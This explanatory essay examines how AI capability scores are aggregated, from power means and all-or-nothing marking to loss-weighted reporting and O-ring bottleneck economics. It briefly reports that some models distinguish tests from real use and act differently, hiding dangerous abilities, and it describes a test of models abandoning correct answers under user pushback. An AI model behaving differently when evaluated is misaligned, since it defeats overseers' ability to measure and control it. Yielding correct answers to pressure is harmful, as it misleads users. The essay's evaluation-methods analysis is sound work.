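Fourati suggests that the substitute could stand for a minimum level of competence or for noise in the measurement. Neither reading justifies a value as small as one millionth. If a model fails all of 300 test tasks, a grader can only be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 1%. To rule out a rate above one millionth with the same confidence, the grader would need about three million failures and no successes. The published AGI results are also in whole points, out of ten for each ability. A substitute of half a point, or 5%, would match the precision of the marking and give a geometric mean of 46%.

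A better defence of a very small number is that GPT-5 may score zero because it was built without any means of storing lasting memories, in which case no number of test tasks would reveal a hidden 1%. But then the geometric mean should be zero, and the published 16% has no meaning.

The coherence score is much less sensitive to the value substituted for zero. It stays between 22% and 24% for a true zero and for both tiny substitutes, and changes noticeably only when the substitute is large enough to count as a little real ability. Averaging over many exponents, as Fourati does, is therefore better than using the geometric mean alone.

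But it requires choosing a range of exponents instead. Fourati averages from -1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a coherence score of 24%. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give about 46%, and from -2 to 1 about 16%. When a profile contains a zero, exponents below 0 give results close to zero, except in a narrow band next to 0. These exponents contribute less than one of GPT-5's 24 points, so its score is about half of 46% mainly because half of the range lies below zero.

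For the same reason, a system with nine perfect scores and a zero gets 38% on Fourati's range of exponents but about 74% on the range from 0 to 1. No test result could show which score is right. Fourati's reason for stopping at -1 is that lower exponents make the score collapse, but GPT-5's score has already collapsed at -1, to about a thousandth of a percent.

### Strict about the level, lenient about the trend

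A strict score may show faster growth than an average, even though it seems more cautious because the number is lower. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the coherence score rose 3.4-fold, while the average rose 2.1-fold.

If every ability improved by the same proportion, all the power means would rise by that proportion. Strict scores rise faster when the weakest abilities are catching up and more slowly when the strongest are pulling ahead. The table below applies three changes to GPT-5's first-version scores.

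| Change to GPT-5 | Average | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 16 | 24 |
| Memory storage from 0% to 1% | 58 | 39 | 36 |
| Memory storage from 0% to 30% | 61 | 55 | 55 |
| Other nine abilities to 100%, memory storage still 0% | 90 | 25 | 38 |

The 30% case is Fourati's simulated successor to GPT-5. In the table, the first percentage point of memory storage adds about 24 points to the geometric mean, while the next 29 percentage points add only 16. Both strict scores also rate a GPT-5 with a modest memory well above a system that matches an educated adult in everything except memory. Some people would agree with that ranking, since a worker who forgets everything overnight is of limited use. But the geometric mean also rewards the first percentage point of memory more than perfecting nine other abilities, and few people would agree with that.

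A strict score can therefore mislead about progress in both directions. While the weakest ability stays at zero, large advances in other abilities barely change the score. When that ability improves even slightly, the score jumps, and a journalist could report that AI had more than doubled its general intelligence in one release. Anyone who uses past scores to predict when AI will reach a given level will get very different answers depending on which of these periods the data cover.

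The same effect appears in real results. In *PRISM-VLM*, Park and Kim (2026) tested 42 small or low-cost models that handle both images and text. They scored each model on seven qualities, including plain accuracy, counting and resistance to trick questions, and combined the scores with a harmonic mean. One score is the share of correct answers a model keeps when a user pushes back three times. Claude Haiku 3, from March 2024, kept 2.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, kept 7.8%.

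Both figures are very poor. Yet largely because of this small improvement, the newer model's strict composite is more than two and a half times the older model's, at 0.305 compared with 0.115. The ordinary average of the same seven scores rose from 0.48 to 0.55. Here the average is the more cautious measure of progress, even though it rates the newer model higher than the strict score does.

Fourati accepts part of this criticism. The paper describes the rules at exponents -0.5 and -1 as "excessively punitive" and rejects the minimum as a measure of progress, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero on it. Fourati concludes that no single number can capture intelligence and recommends that developers report both the average and a coherence measure.

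Fourati also plots the power mean at every exponent from -1 to 1, and argues that real progress towards generality would make the curve both higher and flatter. The curve is more informative than either number alone. As the exponent decreases from 1, GPT-5's curve falls gently to 40% at 0.25, then drops to below 1% at -0.25. A drop that steep means that at least one ability is at or very near zero. The ten original scores show this more directly, though, and also identify the ability.

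### All-or-nothing marking

Strict scoring can also hide progress within a single task. Under all-or-nothing marking, a model gets credit only if every step is right. If a task has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the whole task 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task 59% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Five steps all correct | Twenty steps all correct |
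|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Someone who saw only the last column would report no progress while accuracy per step rose from 60% to 80%, and then a breakthrough between 90% and 99%, even though the underlying improvement could have been steady throughout.

In 2023 this arithmetic became central to a debate about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed absent from smaller language models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. When they marked arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models as right or wrong, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly. When they measured how far each answer was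 from the correct one, the improvement was gradual.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, later narrowed the claim by comparing models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even when the researchers used smoother forms of scoring. So all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden, but some sudden progress is real.

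One of Park and Kim's seven scores is a recent example of strict marking. A model answers three to five questions about an image at once and gets credit only if every answer is right. Across the 42 models, the gap between best and worst was 0.49 on this score and 0.32 on single questions, but the two scores correlated at 0.95, so strict marking widened the differences between models while adding little new information about them.

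The models also did better than simple arithmetic predicts. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of single questions correctly. If its errors were independent and the extra questions equally hard, it would get every question in a set right 22% to 41% of the time, depending on the size of the set, but it did so 56% of the time. Either its errors cluster on the same images or the extra questions are easier. Errors in real tasks often aren't independent either, so the table above shows the general shape of the effect but doesn't predict how any particular agent will score.

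Strict marking and a strict aggregation rule can also compound each other. The all-or-nothing score was the lowest of the seven for 26 of the 42 models, so for most models the harmonic mean gave the most weight to a score that strict marking had already lowered. When Park and Kim gave partial credit instead, the ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation with the original ranking was 0.98). The composite scores would change more, since partial credit can only raise the lowest score.

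The same progress can look quite different on the two kinds of measure. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. Steady gains on the index therefore corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

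If a task consists of independent steps that must all succeed, a model with 90% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of between six and seven steps. At 95%, it has an even chance with 13 or 14. The five-point rise in accuracy halves the errors and about doubles the length of the task. That longer length matters to people who need finished work, but accuracy per step is more useful for judging how quickly the underlying skill is improving.

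### How much the rule changes rankings

The choice of rule affects the order of models much less than it affects their scores. If one model is at least as good as another on every ability, no power mean can rank it lower, because raising any score never lowers the result. GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so every rule from the average to the minimum scores it at least as high as GPT-4. Changing the rule can reverse the order of two models only when each beats the other on at least one ability.

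This helps explain why using averages instead of harmonic means made so little difference to Huang and colleagues' rankings. The best models they tested had fairly even results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on documents of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), scored between 73 and 86 on the composite's three components. The most uneven model, Kimi-Linear, scored 63, 48 and 29. It ranked 24th of 26 under the harmonic mean and would rank 21st under the average.

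Ranking by the minimum, the strictest possible rule, preserved most of the order given by the harmonic mean, with a correlation of 0.945 between the two rankings. The correlation was 0.988 when Huang and colleagues included documents of up to a million tokens.

Park and Kim found nearly the same stability with more varied measures. Their ranking by harmonic mean correlated at 0.94 or higher with the rankings by average, geometric mean and minimum. They prefer the harmonic mean because it overlaps less with plain accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.87 for the average. This is a reasonable argument for reporting a strict score alongside accuracy, but a score that differs more from accuracy is not necessarily a better guide to how useful a model will be. Park and Kim say they have not yet tested whether their score predicts success in real use.

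Individual models can change rank substantially even when two scoring methods are highly correlated. In Park and Kim's data, some models moved by up to ten places between the harmonic mean and the average. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the biggest movers, ranks 36th of 42 under the harmonic mean and would rank nine or ten places higher under the average, because it scored only 7.8% on keeping correct answers under pressure.

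That one score also depends heavily on what counts as failure. In the test, the user first asks the model to reconsider, then expresses doubt, and finally suggests a specific wrong answer. The main score counts any change of answer as a failure. Park and Kim also calculated a version that counts only switching to the suggested wrong answer, which raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.08 to 0.78. Using that version would raise the model's harmonic mean from 0.31 to 0.61, but its average only from 0.55 to 0.65.

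The second version is generous because the test stops as soon as a model changes its answer, so a model that gives way at the first mild question is never shown the wrong suggestion. Park and Kim therefore treat 0.78 as an upper limit. Abandoning a correct answer because a user asks for a second look is also a fault, but a different one from accepting a falsehood. Under the harmonic mean, the choice between these two definitions affects Claude Haiku 4.5's composite score more than all its other results combined could.

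## The case for choosing the direction of caution by the decision

Fourati and the defenders of averages disagree about what a composite score should measure. Reynolds takes a third position, that the choice of aggregation rule should depend on what the reader will do with the score. A company that plans to let an AI agent process its invoices will lose money if the agent is weaker than its score suggested, so a low estimate is safer for the company. For a government official deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards against misuse, the harm comes if the model is stronger than its score suggested, and a low estimate makes that error more likely.

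### How far to lean, and which way

Suppose an evaluator is unsure of a system's true ability and must report one number, *r*. The reader loses *a* for each point by which *r* is too high and *b* for each point by which it is too low. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that the true ability is at or below *r*.

Now raise the report slightly. With probability F(r), the report was already high enough, and the change adds to an overestimate at a cost of a per point. With probability 1 - F(r), the report was too low, and the change saves b per point. Raising the report pays until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

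a × F(r) = b × (1 - F(r)), which gives F(r) = b / (a + b)

The best report is therefore the b/(a + b) quantile, which is the value that the true ability falls below with that probability. If both errors are equally bad, this is the median.

Suppose a system's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. For a buyer who loses three times as much from an overestimate as from an underestimate, the formula gives 1/4, so the number to report is 50, a quarter of the way from 40 to 80. For a safety official who loses nine times as much from an underestimate as from an overestimate, it gives 9/10, so the number is 76. The table shows each reader's expected loss from each report, counting a one-point error in the direction that harms that reader less as a loss of 1.

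| Number reported | Buyer's expected cost | Official's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 102.5 |
| 60 (the midpoint) | 20 | 50 |
| 76 | 48.8 | 18 |

An official who relied on the buyer's cautious number would face more than five times the expected loss of one who used 76. Operations researchers use the same formula for the "newsvendor problem", in which a newspaper seller who loses more from missing a sale than from throwing away an unsold paper should stock more than a typical day's demand.

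The formula also fits yes-or-no decisions. Suppose safeguards are necessary only if the model's ability is above 70, and leaving out necessary safeguards is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary ones. The official should then add safeguards whenever the probability that the ability is above 70 is more than one in ten, and here it is one in four. Comparing 76 with 70 leads to the same decision, while comparing 50 or 60 with 70 would lead the official to add none.

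The right number to report depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate and on the range of plausible abilities, and both are hard to know. If an underestimate is nine times as bad, the shape of the range makes little difference. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would move the official's number from 76 to about 75. But if an underestimate is 999 times as bad, the even range gives just under 80 and the bell curve about 96. Catastrophic risks may well have ratios like that, and the number then depends on the far end of the curve, where evaluators have the least evidence.

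An official can't ignore the harm from overestimates either. Ignoring it would mean setting *a* to zero, and the formula would then give every model the highest possible value, which would make it impossible to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Unnecessary safeguards also block legitimate researchers and delay useful products.

The decision also affects how an evaluator should combine abilities. Strict scores use a power mean with an exponent p below 1, while exponents above 1 move the mean towards the strongest result, approaching the highest score as p grows. The system that scores 90, 90 and 30 gets 54 under the harmonic mean, about 75 at p = 2 and 90 in the limit. A buyer who needs all three abilities has reason to look at the lower figures. But if a danger requires only one of the abilities on which the system scores 90, the system's weakness elsewhere offers no protection,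 so 90 is the relevant number. Similarly, GPT-5's coherence score of 24% would not help an official concerned about mathematics, where the model got full marks.

### Why failed tests of dangerous abilities prove little

When a model passes a test of a dangerous ability, the evaluator knows the model has that ability. A failure is weaker evidence, since the model might pass with better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. For this reason, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024) describes the company's dangerous-capability results as a lower bound.

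The gap can be large. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, although the effort settings also differed. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving a finished model raised benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. People keep finding such improvements for months after a developer finishes testing, so a result that was accurate on release day can soon be too low.

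Another reason for doubt is that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This biases the result in one direction, so a confidence interval calculated from the test data would not account for it.

Developers respond by leaving a margin. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Google DeepMind's framework sets "alert thresholds" far enough below a critical level of capability that a model should not reach that level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattack skills. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical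 level, but sped up its work on safeguards.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar choice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to need them, as it had for earlier models, although it had not established that the model was. The decision follows the same logic as the official's one-in-ten rule, but Anthropic did not publish a probability or a cost ratio, so outsiders cannot tell how cautious it was.

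### When a finding of low risk depends on limited ability

To rule out a danger, an evaluator needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and tests are getting worse at providing one. METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. Although the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on a separate, open-ended research task, METR could not establish an upper bound and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so.

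METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the trend in earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic. By November, the difficulty of measurement had become a theme of METR's work, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

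Mythos 5 was one of the main models covered in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were much less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

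Most of the argument therefore depends on the estimate of capability. Moderately underestimating the models' capability weakens the whole conclusion when the main reason for thinking the risk low is that the models cannot do enough damage, though it would matter little if the main reason were strong safeguards. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

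The October review assesses Anthropic's reasoning and contains no new measurement of what the models can do. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, of the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

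The wording of one figure in Anthropic's report shows why the direction of caution matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly described a significant gain in research speed from AI, though "not yet" a factor of 2. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

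"Not yet 2" is defensible as a best guess and would be suitably modest in an advertisement. But someone watching for research that accelerates itself needs to know how likely it is that the figure has already passed 2, and nothing in the public wording indicated that this was plausible.

### Who should weigh the errors

If the right number depends on how harmful each kind of error is, someone has to judge that harm. The developer is a poor choice because it gains from a high number when selling to customers and from a low one when reassuring regulators. In both cases, the reader needs a number that errs in the other direction.

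Philosophers of science have debated a general version of this problem since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge the evidence strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that people should demand far more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. On this view, weighing the consequences of error is part of a scientist's work.

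Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to the people who face it. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and a mistake that is trivial in one may be disastrous in another, so no single standard of acceptance can suit them all.

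Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted that the probability is 90%. But for Jeffrey, believing something to some degree is different from accepting a further statement about that degree, so no regress arises.

Jeffrey's division of labour would prevent the evaluator and the official from both adjusting the same capability score for caution. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example does the official's calculation and sends only the result, 76. The official takes this for a best guess with 20 points of doubt on either side, a range of 56 to 96, and applies the nine-to-one rule again to get 92. Yet the evaluator was certain that the true ability was no higher than 80. If the evaluator had sent the range of 40 to 80 instead, the official would have arrived at 76.

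But some of Rudner's argument still holds, because evaluators make choices that affect the probabilities. Heather Douglas made this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. Researchers have to decide how to count the doubtful slides before they can calculate a probability. Counting them as tumours will raise more false alarms, while counting them as healthy will miss more real harm.

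AI evaluators face the same choice with doubtful results. METR (2026) found a small example in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which used an internal survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low because later evidence, including its own tests, had shown that the model was not capable enough, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Counting a missing answer as a "no" is cautious when someone is deciding whether to rely on a model, but not in a safety case, where a "no" is evidence that the risk is low.

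Evaluators should let the reader decide what margin of caution to apply to a capability score, as Jeffrey's argument implies. But Rudner's argument holds for the marking, because evaluators must decide how to count doubtful cases before they can report a score. They can at least publish how they handled those cases, so that a reader worried about a different error can count them the other way.

Accountants have faced a similar question, because lenders, shareholders and others with different interests all rely on the same company accounts. They traditionally used prudence, preferring lower figures for profits and assets when in doubt. In 2010 the International Accounting Standards Board, which sets the accounting rules used in most of the world outside the United States, dropped prudence from its conceptual framework. It reasoned that deliberately leaning in one direction is inconsistent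 with neutrality, and that understating assets in one year often leads a company to overstate its performance in later years.

The board restored the word "prudence" in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), defining it as caution when making judgements under uncertainty. A prudent accountant must neither overstate nor understate assets or income. The board added that prudence does not require stronger evidence for gains than for losses, although individual standards may still treat the two differently where that gives more relevant information.

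The board's point about later years applies well to strict scores, which jump when a very weak ability improves slightly. The comparison with accounting is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities. Company accounts are for general use, so the accountant cannot know what each reader will decide. A test meant to warn of one danger has a known purpose, so the evaluator can reasonably choose to lean towards high estimates, as long as they say so.

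### Publishing a profile, a range and a purpose

An evaluator who follows this position would publish a separate result for each ability, with a plausible range, and say which decisions the tests can inform. Hendrycks and colleagues already advise reporting abilities separately. For the system in the earlier example, the evaluator might report a median of 60 and a range of 40 to 80. The evaluator might add that a buyer for whom overestimating is three times as bad as underestimating should plan for 50, and that a safety team for whom underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating should plan for 76.

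Two large frameworks publish profiles. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) presents nine five-level scales covering language, vision, creativity, social interaction and other areas, with human-level ability at the top of each. Experts placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but those ratings are now well out of date. The OECD does not combine the nine scales into a total, so a strength in one area cannot offset a weakness in another. Within each scale, the experts still have to reduce many different skills to one level, so they must decide whether strength in one skill can offset weakness in another.

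*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a three-stage protocol. Evaluators first test a system on a broad set of tasks for each cognitive ability, using private questions so that the system cannot have trained on them. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults. Finally, they compare the system's performance on each ability with the distribution of human results. The protocol has no step for combining results across abilities.

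A system that matched the median adult in mathematics would be in the middle of DeepMind's distribution but would probably score well below 100% on the AGI Score, whose reference is a well-educated adult. Comparing a system with a whole distribution is more informative, since an employer can compare it with the top tenth of people and a safety official can ask how many people could already do what it does. But many of the tests had not been written when DeepMind's framework appeared. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public competition to build them on Kaggle, a data-science contest platform.

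The main objection to profiles is that readers will quote one number anyway. Even in Hendrycks and colleagues' own abstract, the only scores are the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Journalists and ministers have less space and patience than researchers, and if evaluators don't supply a total, someone else can quickly average the profile, probably without saying how.

The earlier example gives an idea of how much readers lose by sharing one number. If the buyer and the official must use the same report, and a unit of loss matters equally for both, their losses add up to 4 for each point of overestimate and 10 for each point of underestimate. The best shared number is then the 10/14 quantile, or about 69. Their combined expected loss is about 57, compared with 33 if each had the best number for their own decision. The shared number is far too high for the buyer, whose expected loss more than doubles.

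A shared median of 60 is worse still, with a combined loss of 70, if both readers use the number exactly as they receive it. But a reader who knows that 60 is the median and that the range runs from 40 to 80 can work out 50 or 76. Nobody can do that from 69 alone, because it already includes a hidden compromise between two people's losses. An evaluator who expects a single number to be quoted would therefore do better to publish the median and put the range in the same sentence, where it is harder to cut.

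## Do weak abilities hold back the whole system?

A buyer who needs several abilities should look at the stricter composite scores only if strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. Whether it can is an empirical question. Economists have long studied a similar question about how far a firm can replace one input with more of another before its output suffers.

### The production function behind the power mean

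A production function is a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a common one, the constant-elasticity function, to combine the tasks that make up an economy. In its simplest form it is

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y_i is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The formula is the power mean with p = (σ − 1)/σ, except that it adds the terms instead of averaging them. Solving for σ gives σ = 1/(1 − p).

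The same result follows from the rate of exchange between two scores, which is the ratio of the higher score to the lower, raised to the power 1 − p. When the rate of exchange changes by 1%, the ratio of the scores changes by 1/(1 − p) percent, and this number is the elasticity. It is infinite for the ordinary average (p = 1), 1 for the geometric mean (p = 0) and one half for the harmonic mean (p = −1), and it falls to zero at the minimum.

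Adding the reciprocals of the scores instead of averaging them lowers the result but doesn't change the trade-offs between scores. For scores of 90, 90 and 30, the harmonic mean is 54, while the sum version gives 18, which is lower than the weakest score.

Anyone who picks an exponent is therefore making a claim, even unintentionally, about how abilities combine in work. Fourati's argument from the definition of AGI doesn't depend on such a claim, because a definition can require every ability, even one the work doesn't need. But Fourati also argues that a severe weakness creates a bottleneck for the whole system, which could turn out to be false.

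### One bad step in ten

The best-known model of bottlenecks comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The O-rings were seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made this one malfunction. In Kremer's model, production takes n tasks, and a worker's quality q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw every time that takes off 5% of its value. Expected output is proportional to the product of all the qualities:

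q_1 × q_2 × ... × q_n

If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten succeed 60% of the time. If one step's success rate falls to 50%, the overall rate drops to 32%.

This change lowers composite scores only slightly. The average of the ten success rates falls from 95% to 90.5%, the geometric mean to 89% and the harmonic mean to 87%. Even the minimum, at 50%, is well above the 32% of jobs that the system finishes. A product of ten numbers is their geometric mean raised to the tenth power, so small differences in the mean become large differences in the share of jobs finished. If work resembles Kremer's model, even a strict score understates the damage that one weak step does to a long job.

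The model also predicts that improving one step raises the success rate of the whole job more when the other steps are good. Each percentage point gained on the tenth step adds about 0.63 points if the other nine are at 95%, but about 0.002 points if they are at 50%. An ordinary average would rise by 0.1 points in both cases.

Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant can't substitute two mediocre chefs for one good one. This assumption is weaker for AI, because a system can easily attempt the same step many times. If a step succeeds half the time, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed 94% of the time. A reliable way to pick out the successful attempt would bring the ten-step job's chance of success back to 59%. This approach works for code with good tests, but much less well for a legal argument that only an expert can check.

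Several economists have applied the model to AI. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, with output equal to the product of the tasks' qualities. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better. The remaining bottlenecks become more valuable, so the worker's income can rise. They conclude that the usual indices of a job's exposure to AI will overstate how many workers AI displaces, because these indices combine the risk to each task linearly. The indices therefore have the same flaw that Fourati sees in the AGI Score.

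The order of the steps also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the share of a job's steps that AI can do is a misleading guide when the steps depend on one another. If AI can do three of six steps, a person hands over the work once when those steps are consecutive, but three times when they alternate with steps that only a person can do. No power mean can reflect this difference, because reordering the scores doesn't change the result.

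It is less clear how many jobs resemble Kremer's model. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partly works. The drummer fits the model, but partly working code can still save time for a colleague who knows how to finish it.

### What economists assume about weak links

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which corresponds to p = -2.33. Their main evidence comes from many studies of how easily firms can replace labour with capital, such as machines and software, which almost always find an elasticity below 1. They cite a meta-analysis that argues for an average of 0.3, and recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks because firms can also move whole tasks from people to machines, which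 makes labour and capital look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

They also point to spending on computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

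The exact elasticity, σ, matters a great deal. Suppose half of an economy's inputs, measured by cost, became unlimited while the other half stayed fixed. If σ is below 1, output would grow by a factor of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) under the formula.

| Elasticity σ | Exponent p | Output after half the inputs become unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | -4 | 1.19 times as high |
| 0.3 | -2.33 | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | -1 | 2 times |
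| 0.7 | -0.43 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | no limit |

The first row matches a figure from Charles Jones's recent work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which GDP rises by only 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of inputs.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because of such assumptions, as *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) observes. Their forecasts also depend on how soon automation comes. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as in the past. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth*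 (2026) expects automation sooner, and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

Fourati's range of exponents stops at -1, so Jones and Tonetti's value is stricter than any the coherence score includes. That gives some support to strict scores, but their elasticity describes tasks in an economy, and abilities within an AI system may combine quite differently. Any exponent at or below zero would also imply that GPT-5, which scored zero for storing long-term memories, produced nothing, yet people got useful work out of it. Either most of that work did not need lasting memory, or something else substituted for it.

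### Workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that developers can often work around a weak ability, and call these workarounds "capability contortions". Developers make up for missing long-term memory by using very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which can hold an entire codebase, and for unreliable recall by letting the model search documents or the web. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds hide the underlying weakness and create a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) agree in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that long contexts are impractical over weeks or months, and describe a full system as arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". Khoja is also a co-author of the AGI Score.

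But the same article has good evidence that a workaround can succeed. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images, and did better than most people. Poor vision had been holding back their reasoning, as the strict side would expect, but a written description removed much of the obstacle, and a person or another program could supply that description.

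It is also hard to say what counts as a workaround. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, uses skill with text to make up for weak reasoning in a single pass. Similarly, people who do long division on paper are still considered able to divide. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can use chain of thought, so they effectively counted one workaround as part of the model's ability while treating others as contortions. The need for extra computing power can't be what separates them, because chain of thought needs it too.

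A better test is whether the workaround still works when the job changes. A long context window can replace memory fairly well during an afternoon of programming, but poorly over six months of employment. The elasticity of substitution between context and memory would be high for short jobs and low for long ones, so an evaluator would have to say which kind of job the score is for.

Some workarounds succeed because the model is far better than people at something else. A model reads fast enough to reread a whole codebase every morning, which a person with amnesia could not do. The AGI Score caps each ability at 100%, so it doesn't count this surplus. Even the ordinary average therefore doesn't fully reflect how much strong abilities make up for weak ones in practice.

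Jones and Tonetti's model offers a way to count workarounds and still aggregate strictly. In it, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper, but substitution between tasks is difficult. An evaluator could similarly score each function by the best available means, whether the AI model, a tool or a person, and then combine the functions under a strict rule. If a long context window were worth 30% for memory in some job, GPT-5 would match Fourati's simulated successor on that job, and most of the gap between its average and its coherence score would disappear. For GPT-5, at least, the dispute is more about whether its zero for memory should stand than about the exponent.

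### Weaknesses that users cannot see

A workaround only helps if somebody knows where the weakness is. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that users often don't know this, because a system can answer one question correctly and then fail on another that looks almost the same. Gans cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that seemed similar.

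In the model, tasks lie along a line. The system knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task at x, between known points at a and b, the expected squared error is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points, largest midway between them, and larger when the gap between them is longer. Users know roughly how good the system is overall, but not how far their own task is from a known point.

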